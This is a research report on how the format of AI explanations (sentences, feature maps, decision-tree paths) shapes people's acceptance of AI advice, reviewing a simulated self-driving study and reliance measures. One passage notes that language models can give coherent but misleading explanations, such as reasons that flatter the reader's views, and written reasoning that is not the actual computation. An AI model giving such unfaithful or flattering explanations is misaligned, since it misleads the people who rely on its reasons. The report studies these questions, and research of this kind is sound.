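# How explanation format affects whether people accept AI advice

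## What forms can an explanation take, and what counts as accepting advice?

Many AI systems suggest an answer, such as a diagnosis, a verdict on a loan application or a direction at a junction, and a person then follows or ignores it. In *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making*, Lai, Chen and colleagues (2021) surveyed more than 100 papers on this arrangement, with tasks ranging from predicting whether a defendant will reoffend to guessing how high a song will climb in the charts. Since the AI is sometimes wrong, designers often show a reason next to the suggestion, hoping that a bad reason will help people recognize bad advice. The field that builds and tests such reasons is called explainable AI.

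The reasons for a piece of AI advice can appear as a sentence, a picture or a diagram. *Explanation format* means this form, as distinct from the reasons themselves. Researchers compare formats to learn whether the form alone changes what people do with advice, and whether the format people prefer is the one that helps them.

### One suggestion in three formats

Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2025) simulated a self-driving car that asks its passenger for directions and offers a suggestion at each junction, such as a left turn. The experiment was first presented in 2024 and is reported in *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability*.

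A *language explanation* justifies the advice in ordinary sentences. For example, the car recommends going left "because there is a construction project in our path if we turn right".

A *feature map*, also called a saliency map or heat map, is the input with the parts that influenced the AI's decision highlighted. The passenger sees the street ahead with a green blob over the road to the left, red blobs over the directions the car did not choose, and colour on the outlines of trees and buildings.

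A *decision-tree path* is a flow chart of true/false checks with the route to the advice marked. If the advice is "turn left", one check might be whether there is construction on the right-hand road. Blue stands for true and red for false.

These displays carry slightly different information. The sentence names the construction site. The map colors the right-hand road red without showing what is wrong there, and Silva and colleagues acknowledge that their maps did not necessarily contain anything about obstacles or the goal. The tree also shows the checks that would have led to a different turn. So an experiment that compares formats usually varies some of the content too, and a difference in results can come from either.

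### How each format is made

The simplest way to produce a language explanation is to use a template, a fixed sentence with slots for the direction and the reason. Silva and colleagues had six possible sentences in their first experiment and increased this to 47 in their second because some participants had begun to memorise the correct ones.

A language model can also write the explanation. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) sorts the methods by the order in which the model produces the answer and the explanation. In predict-then-explain systems, the model chooses an answer and then writes a justification for it, so the text cannot have influenced the answer. In explain-then-predict systems, the model writes the explanation first and uses it to infer the answer. Other systems produce both together. Chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model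 writes out intermediate steps before it answers, began as a way to get better answers, and people only later started reading the steps as explanations.

Feature maps are calculated from the model. One method hides part of the input, runs the model again and records how far its confidence in the original answer falls; if the fall is large, the map shows that part in a strong colour. Another uses gradients, which measure how much the model's output would shift if each pixel or word changed very slightly. Sun also describes methods that fit a simple, readable model to the complex one's behaviour around a single case, and methods that average what each word contributes across many combinations of the other words. These methods usually produce one importance score per pixel, region or word, which leaves out how the parts work together. For example, a fact-checking model may rely on the match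 between a name in the claim and the same name in the evidence, but separate scores for the two words cannot show that match.

A program draws a decision-tree path by starting at the top of a tree, applying each check to the case and marking the branches it takes. The tree may be the system that makes the decisions, or developers may train it afterwards to copy the answers of a larger model that nobody can read directly.

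### Faithful records and plausible stories

Whether any of these displays shows how the AI reached its answer depends on how the display was made, though it is natural to assume that it does. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates two qualities that researchers often run together. An explanation is *faithful* to the extent that it accurately reflects the model's reasoning process, and *plausible* to the extent that it convinces people. It can have either quality without the other. In the paper's example, a judge reads a prediction about reoffending and believes that the explanation next to it shows the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome there, because the judge has no reason to doubt it.

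Language explanations come with the weakest guarantee that they reflect how the system reached its answer. A template contains whatever its author put in. For text from a language model, the position paper *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) argues that faithfulness is questionable because the model writes its explanation by the same process that produced the answer, with no access to information about that process. Asking for an explanation may also change the answer, and models can produce coherent but misleading reasons, for instance by flattering the reader's views. *State over Tokens* (2025) points out that a model's written steps can correctly derive the answer without being the computation that produced it, and can leave out factors that changed the result.

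Researchers can detect some unfaithful text explanations. In one test that Sun describes, they insert a word into the input, and if the answer changes, a faithful explanation should mention that word. Critics object that passing this test shows only that the model's outputs are consistent with each other. Sun concludes that researchers have not settled what the existing tests measure.

*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast scans, defines a faithful feature map as one that marks every region that substantially influences the model's output and no others. Feature maps can meet this standard, but according to the paper, visual inspection cannot establish whether they do. Some methods produce maps that depend so little on the model's internal parameters that they would look much the same for a model that had learned something else. The usual check, called deletion,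 is to remove the highlighted parts and see whether the model's answer deteriorates faster than when random parts are removed.

Results differ by system, even for the same technique. Grad-CAM, a common gradient method for images, is one example. In *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026), deleting pixels in the order ranked by the Grad-CAM map cut the model's confidence about 2.6 times faster than deleting them at random, over 200 test images. In *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026), which tested a detector of AI-generated pictures, a Grad-CAM map did slightly worse than a random one on fully synthetic images. That comparison removed pixels only by blurring them, and the ranking might change with another method. Still, a reader who saw both maps would have no way to know which to believe.

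A decision-tree path has the best claim to be a faithful record of the computation, but only if the tree itself makes the decision. If the tree imitates another model, the path describes only the imitation. Developers then report the tree's *fidelity*, the share of cases in which it gives the same answer as the original model. At 95% fidelity, one path in 20 leads to an answer the original did not give. In the other 19 cases, the two may still have reached the same answer by different routes, because matching answers prove matching reasoning only on the assumption that models that decide alike also reason alike. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim to check.

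Faithfulness is also separate from usefulness. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People would trust the sensible-looking highlights, doubt the silly ones and make better decisions, even though none of the highlights showed what the model had relied on. So an experiment in which people decide well with a format does not show that the format reveals the AI's reasoning.

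### Scripted and model-generated explanations

In many experiments, the AI has no reasoning for an explanation to reflect faithfully. Researchers instead write a *scripted explanation* and present it as the AI's own. Silva and colleagues made all their explanations by hand before the study. A route-planning program found the best turn, but about 30% of the time the car suggested the opposite turn and gave a flawed reason, such as the weather or the president's motorcade. Even the decision trees, the format that could most plausibly be faithful, played no part in choosing the turn.

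Scripting explanations lets researchers decide exactly when one is bad and keep the formats roughly comparable, but it makes studies less realistic. Silva's participants learned in advance that a reason about the weather meant the advice was wrong, and real systems seldom give such a clear signal.

Some studies use model-generated explanations, taken from a working system. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.1 judge whether used cars were overpriced, once from the photographs, once from the technical details and once from both. The model gave a short explanation with each verdict. Such explanations are closer to what people see in practice, but researchers have less control over how the good ones differ from the bad ones.

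### Counting acceptance

The simplest measure is the *acceptance rate*, the share of all advice, right or wrong, that a person follows. It combines following right advice with following wrong advice. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2023) separates the two by sorting decisions by whether the person followed the advice and whether the advice was right, which gives four outcomes. The table shows these outcomes for an invented AI that makes 100 suggestions, 70 right and 30 wrong, to people who see its reasons in format A or format B.

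| | Person accepts | Person rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right (70)** | Correct decision. A: 63, B: 56 | Under-reliance. A: 7, B: 14 |
| **Advice is wrong (30)** | Over-reliance. A: 21, B: 9 | Correct decision. A: 9, B: 21 |

*Over-reliance*, which some studies call inappropriate compliance, is accepting wrong advice. *Under-reliance* is rejecting right advice. An explanation format can raise acceptance and still lead to worse decisions. Suppose an AI makes 100 suggestions, 70 right and 30 wrong. With format A, people accept 63 right and 21 wrong suggestions. Their acceptance rate is 84%, and they decide correctly 72 times (63 right suggestions accepted plus 9 wrong ones rejected). With format B, they accept 56 right and 9 wrong suggestions. Their acceptance rate is only 65%, but they decide correctly 77 times (56 + 21).

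The formats differ in *discrimination*, which is how much more often a person accepts right advice than wrong advice. Users of format A accept 90% of the right suggestions and 70% of the wrong ones, a gap of 20 percentage points. Users of format B accept 80% of the right suggestions and 30% of the wrong ones, a gap of 50 points.

A higher acceptance rate is therefore neither a success nor a failure in itself. If people keep the same habits while the AI improves to 90 right suggestions in 100, format A yields 84 correct decisions and format B 79, because B's more sceptical users have fewer errors to catch. Taking every suggestion would yield 90. The two formats do equally well when the AI is right 80% of the time.

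The acceptance rate alone does not determine how many decisions are correct. Schoeffer and colleagues give an example of ten decisions in which the AI is right seven times and a person accepts seven of its suggestions. The person gets 100%, 80%, 60% or 40% of the decisions right, depending on which seven they accept. Schoeffer and colleagues also apply the terms over-reliance and under-reliance to totals, comparing the overall acceptance rate with the AI's accuracy. By that measure, format B's users under-rely because their acceptance rate of 65% is below the AI's accuracy of 70%, even though they accepted nine wrong suggestions. In this report, both terms refer to single decisions.

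A fuller display can make people accept more advice, whether it is right or wrong. Mishra and colleagues gave 240 people advice on used-car prices that was right 75% of the time. The group with the barest display saw only the verdict. The group with the fullest display also saw separate verdicts from the photographs and the technical details, with an explanation for each. Acceptance of right advice was 67.8% in the first group and 77.4% in the second, while acceptance of wrong advice was 56.2% and 64.6%. Discrimination, the gap between these two rates, hardly differed, at about 12 points and about 13. Correct decisions still rose from 61.8% to 66.9%, because people who agree more often with an AI that is usually right make more correct decisions. Looking only at correct decisions would therefore suggest that the fuller display helped people judge the advice. Both groups did worse than the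 75% they would have achieved by accepting everything.

All these calculations assume that a person who rejects wrong advice ends up with the right answer. This is always true when there are only two options. Silva and colleagues made it true for their car by making each wrong suggestion the exact opposite of the right turn, and by closing off one direction when the right choice was straight on. But a doctor who rejects a wrong diagnosis still has to find the correct one among many. *Error recovery* means rejecting wrong advice and then choosing the correct answer. If people in the invented example recovered from only one rejected error in three, format A would yield 66 correct decisions and format B 63, reversing their ranking. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) recommends that evaluations measure error recovery, among other things.

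Raees and Papangelis (2026) note in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that agreement alone does not show how the AI's advice affected a decision. A person who agrees with the AI might have chosen the same answer without it. Some researchers therefore ask for an answer before and after showing the advice, and count the changes. Schoeffer and colleagues caution that people may stick to their first answer, and that many real settings do not ask for an answer before giving advice.

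### Preference, performance and study design

*Preference* is what people say they like, trust or find useful, as measured by ratings or rankings. *Performance* is how well they do the task, measured against a known right answer. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, reviewed 97 user studies of explanations and also separated trust and usability from the performance of people working with AI. The distinction is easy to miss because some researchers treat acceptance as a measure of trust. Trust is an attitude to the system as a whole, and a person in a hurry may accept advice from a system they do not trust.

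Each participant works with every format in a *within-subjects design* and with only one in a *between-subjects design*. Silva's first experiment used a within-subjects design with 30 people.

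## What happens when the same people use all three formats?

The 30 people in the first driving experiment guided the simulated car with sentences, feature maps and decision-tree paths in turn, then ranked them. They liked sentences best, and they accepted wrong advice less often with sentences than with maps. They liked trees least and took longest to read them, yet with trees they were the least likely to follow one mistake with another. The advantage of sentences over maps may partly reflect the instructions, because the researchers had told participants in advance what a bad reason looks like, and a bad reason is easier to find in a sentence than in a coloured picture.

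Silva and colleagues published the experiment on 11 March 2024, in the proceedings of a conference on human-robot interaction, and posted the paper with its supplement online a year later. They don't say when they ran the sessions. At least 17 people had taken part when Tambwekar, Silva and Gombolay (2023) reported their first results in *The Design and Preliminary Results of a User Study Measuring Diverse Explainability*. The experiment was probably complete by the end of May 2023, because *PhD Defense by Andrew Silva* (2023), a Georgia Tech notice from that time, already mentions a follow-up that used its data. In the follow-up, a system chose the format for each person.

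### Nine trips through a simulated city

The participants were mostly university students. Their average age was 23.8, and 70% were men. Each came to the lab for 60 to 75 minutes and received $20.

The city was a seven-by-seven grid. Construction sites and car crashes blocked some of the roads, which left one best route to the destination. At every junction the car stopped and waited for the participant to choose a direction. A small map showed the car and the destination but not the blocked roads, so participants could see roughly which way to head. They needed the car's advice to avoid the obstacles. A wrong turn took them down a blocked road and back again, or onto a much slower route.

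Participants made eleven trips. The first two were practice, with the formats mixed. On each of the other nine, the car used one format throughout, then switched to another for the next trip. Everyone made three trips per format. The start, destination and blocked roads changed every time, so nobody could learn a route by heart.

Three formats can be shown in six orders, and Silva and colleagues assigned five people to each. On each trip, ten people were reading sentences, ten were looking at maps and ten were following trees. People improve with practice and get tired after an hour, so if trees had always come last, nobody could have separated the effect of the trees from the effects of practice and tiredness.

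Using the same 30 people for all three formats also keeps differences between people out of the comparison. Silva and colleagues observed that people differed widely at this task. With three separate groups of ten, a few good navigators in one group could have decided the result.

A drawback of this design is that people apply what they learn from one format to the next. Someone who learns from a sentence explanation that a mention of the radio is a bad sign will also look for the radio in the tree. This probably makes the differences between formats look smaller than they would if each format were tested on a separate group of newcomers.

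### The taught sign of an error

Participants knew in advance that some of the car's suggestions would be wrong, and about 30% were. The follow-up experiment used the same rule, and its briefing, printed in the supplement, told participants that the car was good at estimating obstacles on the way to the goal. But when it focused on external factors such as the weather, the time of day, rush-hour traffic or the radio, it was malfunctioning, and they should do the opposite of what it suggested.

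A typical correct explanation was "we should continue straight because it is the shortest path to the goal". A typical incorrect one was "we should turn right because clear skies could impair our cameras". The briefing left out one kind of bad reason, the president's motorcade, so participants had to learn that one during practice.

The sign looked different in each format. It was a word or phrase in a sentence, colour on the sky in a feature map, and a check on something like rush-hour traffic along the marked path in a tree. The tree could also contain such checks on branches the car had not used, which participants had to ignore. For example, a weather check on one side of the tree did not count against advice that came from the other side.

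The sign was also perfectly reliable, because every wrong suggestion came with a bad reason and every right suggestion came with a good one. A participant who applied the rule at every junction would have made no mistakes. Over-reliance in this experiment means missing a sign the researchers had described beforehand, or seeing it and following the suggestion anyway. Silva and colleagues compare the task to debugging, in which a person looks through a system's reasons for one that does not belong.

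### How the formats compared

Silva and colleagues report four comparisons between the formats.

| Measure | Result | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Preference ranking | Sentences above maps, maps above trees | F(2, 84) = 35.1, p < 0.001 |
| Over-reliance | Lower with sentences than with maps | Friedman χ²(2) = 12.23, p = 0.002 |
| Time before choosing | Longer with trees than with either other format | Friedman χ²(2) = 24.47, p < 0.001 |
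| Consecutive mistakes | Fewer with trees than with either other format | F(2, 74) = 8.03, p < 0.001 |

F compares the differences between the formats' average scores with the variation in scores that has other causes. Chance tends to produce a value near 1, so 35.1 is a very clear result. The scores come from a survey of five ranking questions at the end of the session. In the version that Tambwekar and colleagues describe, people ranked which formats they liked most and least, and which were fastest, slowest, easiest and hardest to use. The preference score therefore includes judgements about speed and effort, so a tree loses points for being slow even if the reader thinks the extra time was well spent.

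Friedman's test ranks each person's three scores and checks whether one format ranks lowest or highest more often than expected by chance. If all 30 people had shown the same order, the statistic would have been 60. Dividing the over-reliance result by 60 gives 0.20, on a scale from 0 (no agreement between people's orders) to 1 (identical orders). The same calculation for reading time gives 0.41, so people were much more alike in being slow with trees than in which format made them over-rely on the advice.

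The over-reliance test shows a difference but not its size. Silva and colleagues plot the rates in a chart and give only the test results in the text. Running several tests is of little concern here, because all four results would remain significant after a strict correction for multiple tests.

Silva and colleagues conclude that language explanations beat both other formats on most measures, and call them the "gold standard" for this task. The reported results support this fairly well for the comparison with maps, but only on preference and speed for the comparison with trees. Silva and colleagues report no significant difference in over-reliance between language explanations and trees, and trees did better on consecutive mistakes.

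A consecutive mistake is one that comes straight after another, whether the person accepted wrong advice or rejected right advice. Silva and colleagues divided each person's number of consecutive mistakes by their total number of mistakes. This measures what people do after a mistake, so someone who does well overall can still score badly. A person who made only two mistakes, one straight after the other, would score worse than a person who made ten, only two of them in a row.

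Silva and colleagues suggest that a tree makes it easier for people to see why the last decision was wrong and to correct their understanding of the car. They note that this fits an earlier experiment in which people predicted a highway car's moves better with trees, although they preferred text. The explanation is plausible and has some support from the way the trees worked. The car showed the same tree at every junction and only the marked path changed, so a participant who had just gone wrong at the rush-hour check knew where to look next time. But people also spent longer on trees, and the extra time alone may have prevented repeated mistakes. To separate the two effects, an experiment would have to make people spend the same amount of time on every format.

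### Why a sentence may have passed the test more easily

The briefing taught the rule in words, so participants only had to recognise those words when they read a sentence such as the one about clear skies. With a map, they had to translate the rule into a picture and notice the colour on the sky among other coloured areas. Some of those areas were trees and buildings, so anyone who took the rule about external factors literally had some reason to distrust a correct map.

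The formats also differed in how they supported correct advice. A sentence could give a positive reason to accept it, such as the shortest path or a crash ahead. With a map, the only sign of correct advice was that the sky was uncoloured, so participants had to infer that the advice was good from the absence of something bad.

The test favoured maps in one respect, because they had only one sign that the car was malfunctioning, while sentences and trees had half a dozen, some of which went against common sense. For example, rush-hour traffic meant that the car was malfunctioning, though most drivers would consider it a good reason to take another road. People still accepted more wrong advice with maps, so the disadvantage of these particular maps is probably real. It may not extend to feature maps in general, since a map that marked the crash or the construction site might have done much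 better.

Because they had been taught the sign, participants also didn't have to work out whether a reason was true, which is the hardest part of judging it. If the car mentioned construction and nothing else, the advice was good, and they never had to check whether there really was construction on the right. A system in real use can give a relevant reason that is false, and a reader who looks only for odd topics will accept it. Silva and colleagues argue that their findings extend to any task in which people use explanations built from recognisable concepts, because an out-of-place feature often reveals a mistake. That is reasonable for users who already know which features are out of place, but the experiment provides no evidence about users who have to find that out for themselves.

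Memory may also have helped, since there were only six sentences and some participants memorised the correct ones. A person who recognises a sentence can accept the advice without thinking about the reason. This could partly explain why over-reliance was low and responses were fast with sentences.

Silva and colleagues changed the materials before the follow-up to address the problem. They wrote more sentences, added one check and two end points to the tree, and varied the colour and brightness of buildings and trees in the maps. They then tried the new versions on 12 more people. None of them managed to memorise the correct explanations, and the results did not differ significantly from those of the first experiment. This is mildly reassuring, but a test on 12 people could detect only a large change, so the advantage of sentences could still have shrunk considerably.

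The researchers also scripted every explanation and made only one version of each format: one small set of sentences, one style of map and one tree. A clumsier tree or a clearer map could have changed the order.

Finally, every participant always saw some explanation, so the experiment does not show whether sentences protected people from wrong advice or maps made them more gullible than they would have been with the suggestion alone. According to *Education History*, a page on Silva's own website, the lab had previously included a condition without explanations in a 2022 comparison of several kinds of explanation with 286 people. Such a condition would have been awkward in the driving experiment, because participants without an explanation would have had no sign of error to look for, but it would have shown how often people go wrong with only the small map and their own sense of direction.

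### Following advice that one knows to be wrong

Silva and colleagues use over-reliance to measure understanding, reasoning that people who understand a format better should accept wrong advice less often. But their supplement describes behaviour that weakens this link.

Suppose the destination is just to the left, with a construction site in between. The car wrongly suggests turning left and gives a bad reason. Some participants recognised the reason as bad but turned left anyway because their destination was that way, often hoping that "this time it will be right". This counted as over-reliance in the experiment, even though they had understood the explanation.

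The same temptation also led to under-reliance. When the car correctly suggested the long way round, here too some people realised they should comply but still tried the direct road.

According to the supplement, participants commonly struggled in this way. This struggle probably did not create the difference between sentences and maps by itself. If everyone made the trips in the same sequence, each route came up equally often with each format, so tempting shortcuts were spread evenly across the formats. But sentences may have helped people resist the shortcuts more than maps did, because a sentence could name the obstacle on the shortcut and a map did not. That effect would come from the content of the sentence and would have little to do with whether people could tell good reasons from bad ones.

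If participants had marked each explanation as sound or faulty before choosing a direction, the researchers could have counted the signs participants missed separately from those they noticed but ignored.

### What happened to the right advice?

Sentences might simply have made participants warier of everything the car suggested, which would have lowered over-reliance but raised under-reliance. Silva and colleagues do not report how often people accepted correct advice with each format, so we can't work out from their results how well people told correct advice from incorrect advice.

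The omission matters because right suggestions were more than twice as common as wrong ones. If 70 of 100 suggestions are right and 30 are wrong, a format that reduces acceptance of wrong advice by 10 percentage points prevents 3 mistakes. If it also reduces acceptance of right advice by 5 percentage points, it causes 3.5 new ones. A comparison of total mistakes would show whether something like this happened. Silva and colleagues list total mistakes among their measures, and they write in their introduction that language led to fewer mistakes than the other formats. But for the first experiment, the only result of this kind they report is that people over-relied on the AI less with sentences than with maps.

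The supplement also contains a second result, for what it calls correct non-compliance, apparently the rejection of wrong advice. The statistic is identical to the one for over-reliance, 12.23 with p = 0.002. This could be a copying error, but the two values would have to match if Silva and colleagues calculated both measures as shares of the wrong advice. A person who accepts 20% of the wrong suggestions rejects the other 80%, so the order of each person's three scores on one measure is reversed on the other. Friedman's test uses only that order, and reversing it for everyone leaves the statistic unchanged.

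Other versions of the work do not settle which it was. The abstract of the 2024 conference paper mentions a difference in performance but doesn't specify the measure. Tambwekar's dissertation, *Human-Centered Specification and Explanation for Mixed-Initiative Interactions* (2024), has a chapter on the experiment that repeats 12.23 for over-reliance but gives no figure for correct rejection. On either reading, the second statistic adds no new evidence and doesn't show what people did with correct advice.

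### People who did not fit the average

The 2023 report on the first results examines individuals more closely. The 17 participants were 14 men and 3 women aged 18 to 35. As a group, they ranked the formats in the same order as the later 30 participants did (F(2, 45) = 27.99, p < 0.001), and they also accepted wrong advice less often with sentences than with maps (F(2, 32) = 4.36, p < 0.05).

This is not an independent confirmation, because the 17 were very probably the first of the 30. Tambwekar and colleagues were still collecting data and used the same procedure. The later paper did improve the analysis. In 2023, the researchers tested over-reliance with a method that assumes the data follow a bell-shaped distribution. Their data did not, but they argued that the method tolerates this. In 2024, they switched to Friedman's test, which does not need that assumption, and still found the difference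 between sentences and maps.

Tambwekar and colleagues were most interested in the people who differed from the group. About 20% of participants preferred trees to maps, while the group as a whole preferred maps. Five of the 17 did best with a format other than language, and eight did at least as well with another format as with language. Several people performed worst with their favourite format. They conclude that giving everyone the majority's favourite will increase over-reliance in a sizeable minority, and that giving each person their own favourite may not do much better.

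There is fairly good evidence that people prefer different formats, because they ranked them directly. The evidence that different formats help different people is much weaker, because each person saw only a few wrong suggestions in each format. Three trips of ten junctions each would include about nine, so one or two lucky or careless choices can change which format looks best for that person.

Five of the 17 participants (29%) accepted fewer wrong suggestions with a map or a tree than with sentences, but chance could produce a minority of this size even if sentences were best for everyone. Suppose, using made-up rates, that each person sees nine wrong suggestions per format and accepts 10% of them with sentences and 20% with each of the other formats. About 26% of people would still happen to accept fewer with a map or a tree than with sentences. To rule out chance, the researchers would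 have to test the same people again and see whether each one's best format stayed the same.

Silva and colleagues tested whether people do best with the format they prefer. They grouped all 30 participants by stated favourite, compared the groups' performance, and found no significantly different trends. People who favoured maps, for example, did not do best with maps.

These results are not enough to conclude that people choose badly. The group ranking suggests that most of the 30 participants preferred sentences, so few would have preferred maps or trees. In groups that small, even real differences are seldom statistically significant. Participants as a whole also accepted less of the wrong advice with sentences than with maps, so those who preferred sentences chose the better of those two formats in that respect.

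## How can a study tell what people like from what helps them?

To compare preference with performance, researchers need a task with a known right answer and an AI that is sometimes wrong. Nobody can look up which of two job offers a person should have taken, so most experiments use puzzles, quizzes or past cases with a recorded outcome.

If the AI were always right, people would have no errors to catch, and the format that persuaded them most would automatically look the most helpful. If the AI is wrong too often, people may ignore it altogether. Studies often compromise by using an AI that is right about 70% of the time. In a session of 14 to 24 questions, each person then sees only five or six wrong suggestions, so accepting just one of them raises that person's measured over-reliance by 17 to 20 percentage points.

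Researchers need to ask people which explanations they like separately from measuring which ones help. When people say an explanation helped them, they are reporting an impression, and researchers have to check it against whether the same people accepted right advice and rejected wrong advice.

### Separating judgement from willingness to accept

Discrimination is the gap between how often people accept right advice and how often they accept wrong advice. It depends on how well they can tell the two apart, but it also shrinks when they accept nearly everything or nearly nothing. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals from noise, separates people's ability to tell good advice from bad from their overall tendency to accept advice. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applied the theory to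 people who watch an AI for inaccurate or unfair outputs. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) then applied it to people who take advice.

The theory assumes that each suggestion gives a person an impression of how sound it is. Right suggestions seem sounder on average, but the impressions overlap, so some wrong suggestions seem sounder than some right ones. The person accepts any suggestion whose apparent soundness exceeds a threshold. *Sensitivity*, written d′ ("d prime"), is the distance between the average impressions of right and wrong advice, measured in standard deviations. *Bias*, written c, is the position of the threshold. It is zero when the threshold is halfway between the two averages, negative for people who accept readily, and positive for people who tend to refuse.

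Researchers calculate both from the two acceptance rates. If H is the share of right advice that a person accepts, F is the share of wrong advice, and z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a bell curve, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)].

For the invented AI with 70 right and 30 wrong suggestions, the results are:

| | H | F | z(H) | z(F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
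| Format A | 90% | 70% | 1.282 | 0.524 | 0.76 | −0.90 |
| Format B | 80% | 30% | 0.842 | −0.524 | 1.37 | −0.16 |

People accept more advice with format A than with format B (84% against 65%) because their threshold for accepting it is much lower. They are also little more than half as good at telling right advice from wrong. If they kept that ability but adopted the threshold of format B's users, they would accept about 70% of the right advice and 41% of the wrong. The gap between those rates would be 29 points instead of 20, though their judgement would be no better.

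The best threshold depends on how often the AI is wrong and how much harm each kind of mistake does. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), on testing how well people check AI-assisted work, gives a formula for it. When 70% of the advice is right and both mistakes are equally harmful, format B's users are too strict. With the same d′ and a lower threshold, they could make 79 correct decisions in 100 instead of 77. If accepting a wrong suggestion does about twice as much harm as rejecting a right one, their current threshold is close to ideal.

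In the used-car experiment, the fullest display mostly made people more willing to accept the advice. Between the barest display and the fullest, d′ rose only from about 0.31 to 0.38, while c fell from −0.31 to −0.56.

The result also depends on which decisions researchers count. Berger and colleagues looked only at cases where a person's own answer differed from the AI's. Across ten datasets, these people switched to the AI's answer 34% of the time when it was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong. Those averages give a d′ of about 0.43 and a bias (c) of about +0.63, so these people were reluctant to take advice. Counting all decisions would have made them look more willing, because cases where they already agreed with the AI would count as acceptances. Berger and colleagues also analysed 16 conditions with explanations, covering more than 50,000 decisions from experiments published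 between 2019 and 2024, and found no clear pattern in either d′ or bias.

d′ becomes unstable when there are few wrong suggestions. Someone who accepts none of nine wrong suggestions has an acceptance rate of zero, which makes z infinite. The usual correction adds 0.5 to the number of acceptances and 1 to the number of suggestions, giving 0.5 out of 10. One careless acceptance raises this to 1.5 out of 10 and lowers d′ by 0.61, which equals the difference between formats A and B. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* therefore recommends estimating d′ across several test items.

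### One format per person, or all of them

Differences between people make a between-subjects comparison less precise. If one group of n people uses one format and a separate group of n uses the other, the variance of the difference between their average scores is 2σ²/n, where σ is the standard deviation of people's scores. If the same n people use both formats, the variance is 2σ²(1 − r)/n, where r is the correlation between a person's two scores. A correlation of 0.5 halves the variance. Because each person also supplies two scores, the within-subjects design then needs only a quarter as many people for the same precision.

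Brysbaert (2019), in *How Many Participants Do We Have to Include in Properly Powered Experiments?*, takes a difference of 0.4 standard deviations as a reasonable first estimate of the smallest effect worth finding in psychology. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of that size (80% *statistical power*), a study comparing two conditions needs about 52 people if each person goes through both (a within-subjects design), or about 100 people per group if each person goes through only one (a between-subjects design). *Anterograde interference emerges along a gradient as a function of task similarity*, a behavioural experiment from outside AI research, reports a similar reduction in sample size. Its 24 participants each went through every condition, and a between-subjects design would have needed two groups of 46 to detect an effect of the same size.

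Small studies have low power, so they can miss real effects. Their published differences also tend to be exaggerated, because only a large observed difference reaches significance in a small sample. The driving experiment by Silva and colleagues had 30 participants, which gave it only slightly better than even odds of detecting a difference of 0.4 standard deviations between two formats.

The drawback of a within-subjects design is *carry-over*, the effect of one condition on what people do in the next. Jhangiani, Chiang and colleagues (2019), in the textbook *Research Methods in Psychology*, describe several kinds besides practice and fatigue. People judge one thing by comparison with the last, so a mediocre feature map may seem worse right after a clear sentence. People who have seen several formats may also guess what the researchers hope to find and behave accordingly. Fatigue also limits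 how many formats one session can include.

*Counterbalancing* means giving different people the conditions in different orders. The driving experiment used every possible order equally often, which is called complete counterbalancing. This would take 24 orders for four formats and 720 for six. With many formats, researchers can use a Latin square, a smaller set of orders in which each format appears once in every position. A Latin square does not necessarily balance which format follows which. The textbook says its example (ABCD, BCDA, CDAB, DABC) does, but B comes immediately after A in three of the four orders. In ABDC, BCAD, CDBA and DACB, each format appears once in every position and comes immediately after each of the others once.

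Counterbalancing the order of formats spreads the effects of practice and tiredness evenly, but it cannot remove carry-over that works in only one direction. Suppose reading sentences teaches people something that later lowers their over-reliance with trees by 10 percentage points, while trees teach them nothing useful for sentences. If half the people start with each format, the average over-reliance for trees will be 5 points too low. Researchers can check for this by comparing only the first format each person used. That comparison is free of carry-over, but it has less statistical power because it compares different people.

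Only people who have used several formats can rank them. If separate groups each rate one format, they may judge by different standards. The psychologist Michael Birnbaum (1999) asked one group to rate how large the number 9 is and another group to rate 221, on a scale from 1 to 10. The average rating was 5.13 for 9 and 3.10 for 221, probably because people compared each number with others that had the same number of digits. Similarly, people who have only seen a feature map may compare it with other pictures, without considering that the explanation could have been a sentence.

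Most users of a real system see only the format its designers chose, so a between-subjects design, where each participant sees one format, is often better for predicting what they will do. A within-subjects design, where each participant sees several, is closer to a system that lets users choose a format.

Whichever design researchers choose, each person usually makes many decisions, and those decisions are related. Ten acceptances by one trusting person say less about people in general than one acceptance from each of ten people. A statistical model can allow for this with a term for each participant. For example:

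z(chance of accepting) = b + d × R + u

Here R is 1 for right advice and 0 for wrong advice, and u is each participant's tendency to accept advice. The coefficient d is the d′ of signal detection theory. If researchers let b and d vary by format, they can test whether a format makes people more willing to accept advice and whether it makes them better at telling right advice from wrong.

### Eight groups and no difference in acceptance

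*Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Silva, Schrum and colleagues, 2022), from the same laboratory as the driving study, found that people rated explanations differently without acting on them differently. The experiment recruited 286 people online and assigned each to one of eight conditions.

Participants answered common-sense questions about short stories, such as which pet fits a description of its care. A pictured robot suggested one of four answers. Depending on the group, it added:

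- a sentence naming the most relevant feature;
- a sentence about what would have changed the answer;
- a decision tree with three checks;
- a table of probabilities for the four answers;
- a statement that a certain percentage of experts had chosen the answer;
- three similar cases;
- a relevance score for each feature of the story;
- or nothing.

The researchers scripted all the explanations. In the main part, the robot answered 5 of 14 questions wrong, and each time its explanation supported the wrong answer. Participants had not been taught any signs of an error. They were also told that a different robot answered each question, so they had little reason to study any one robot's habits.

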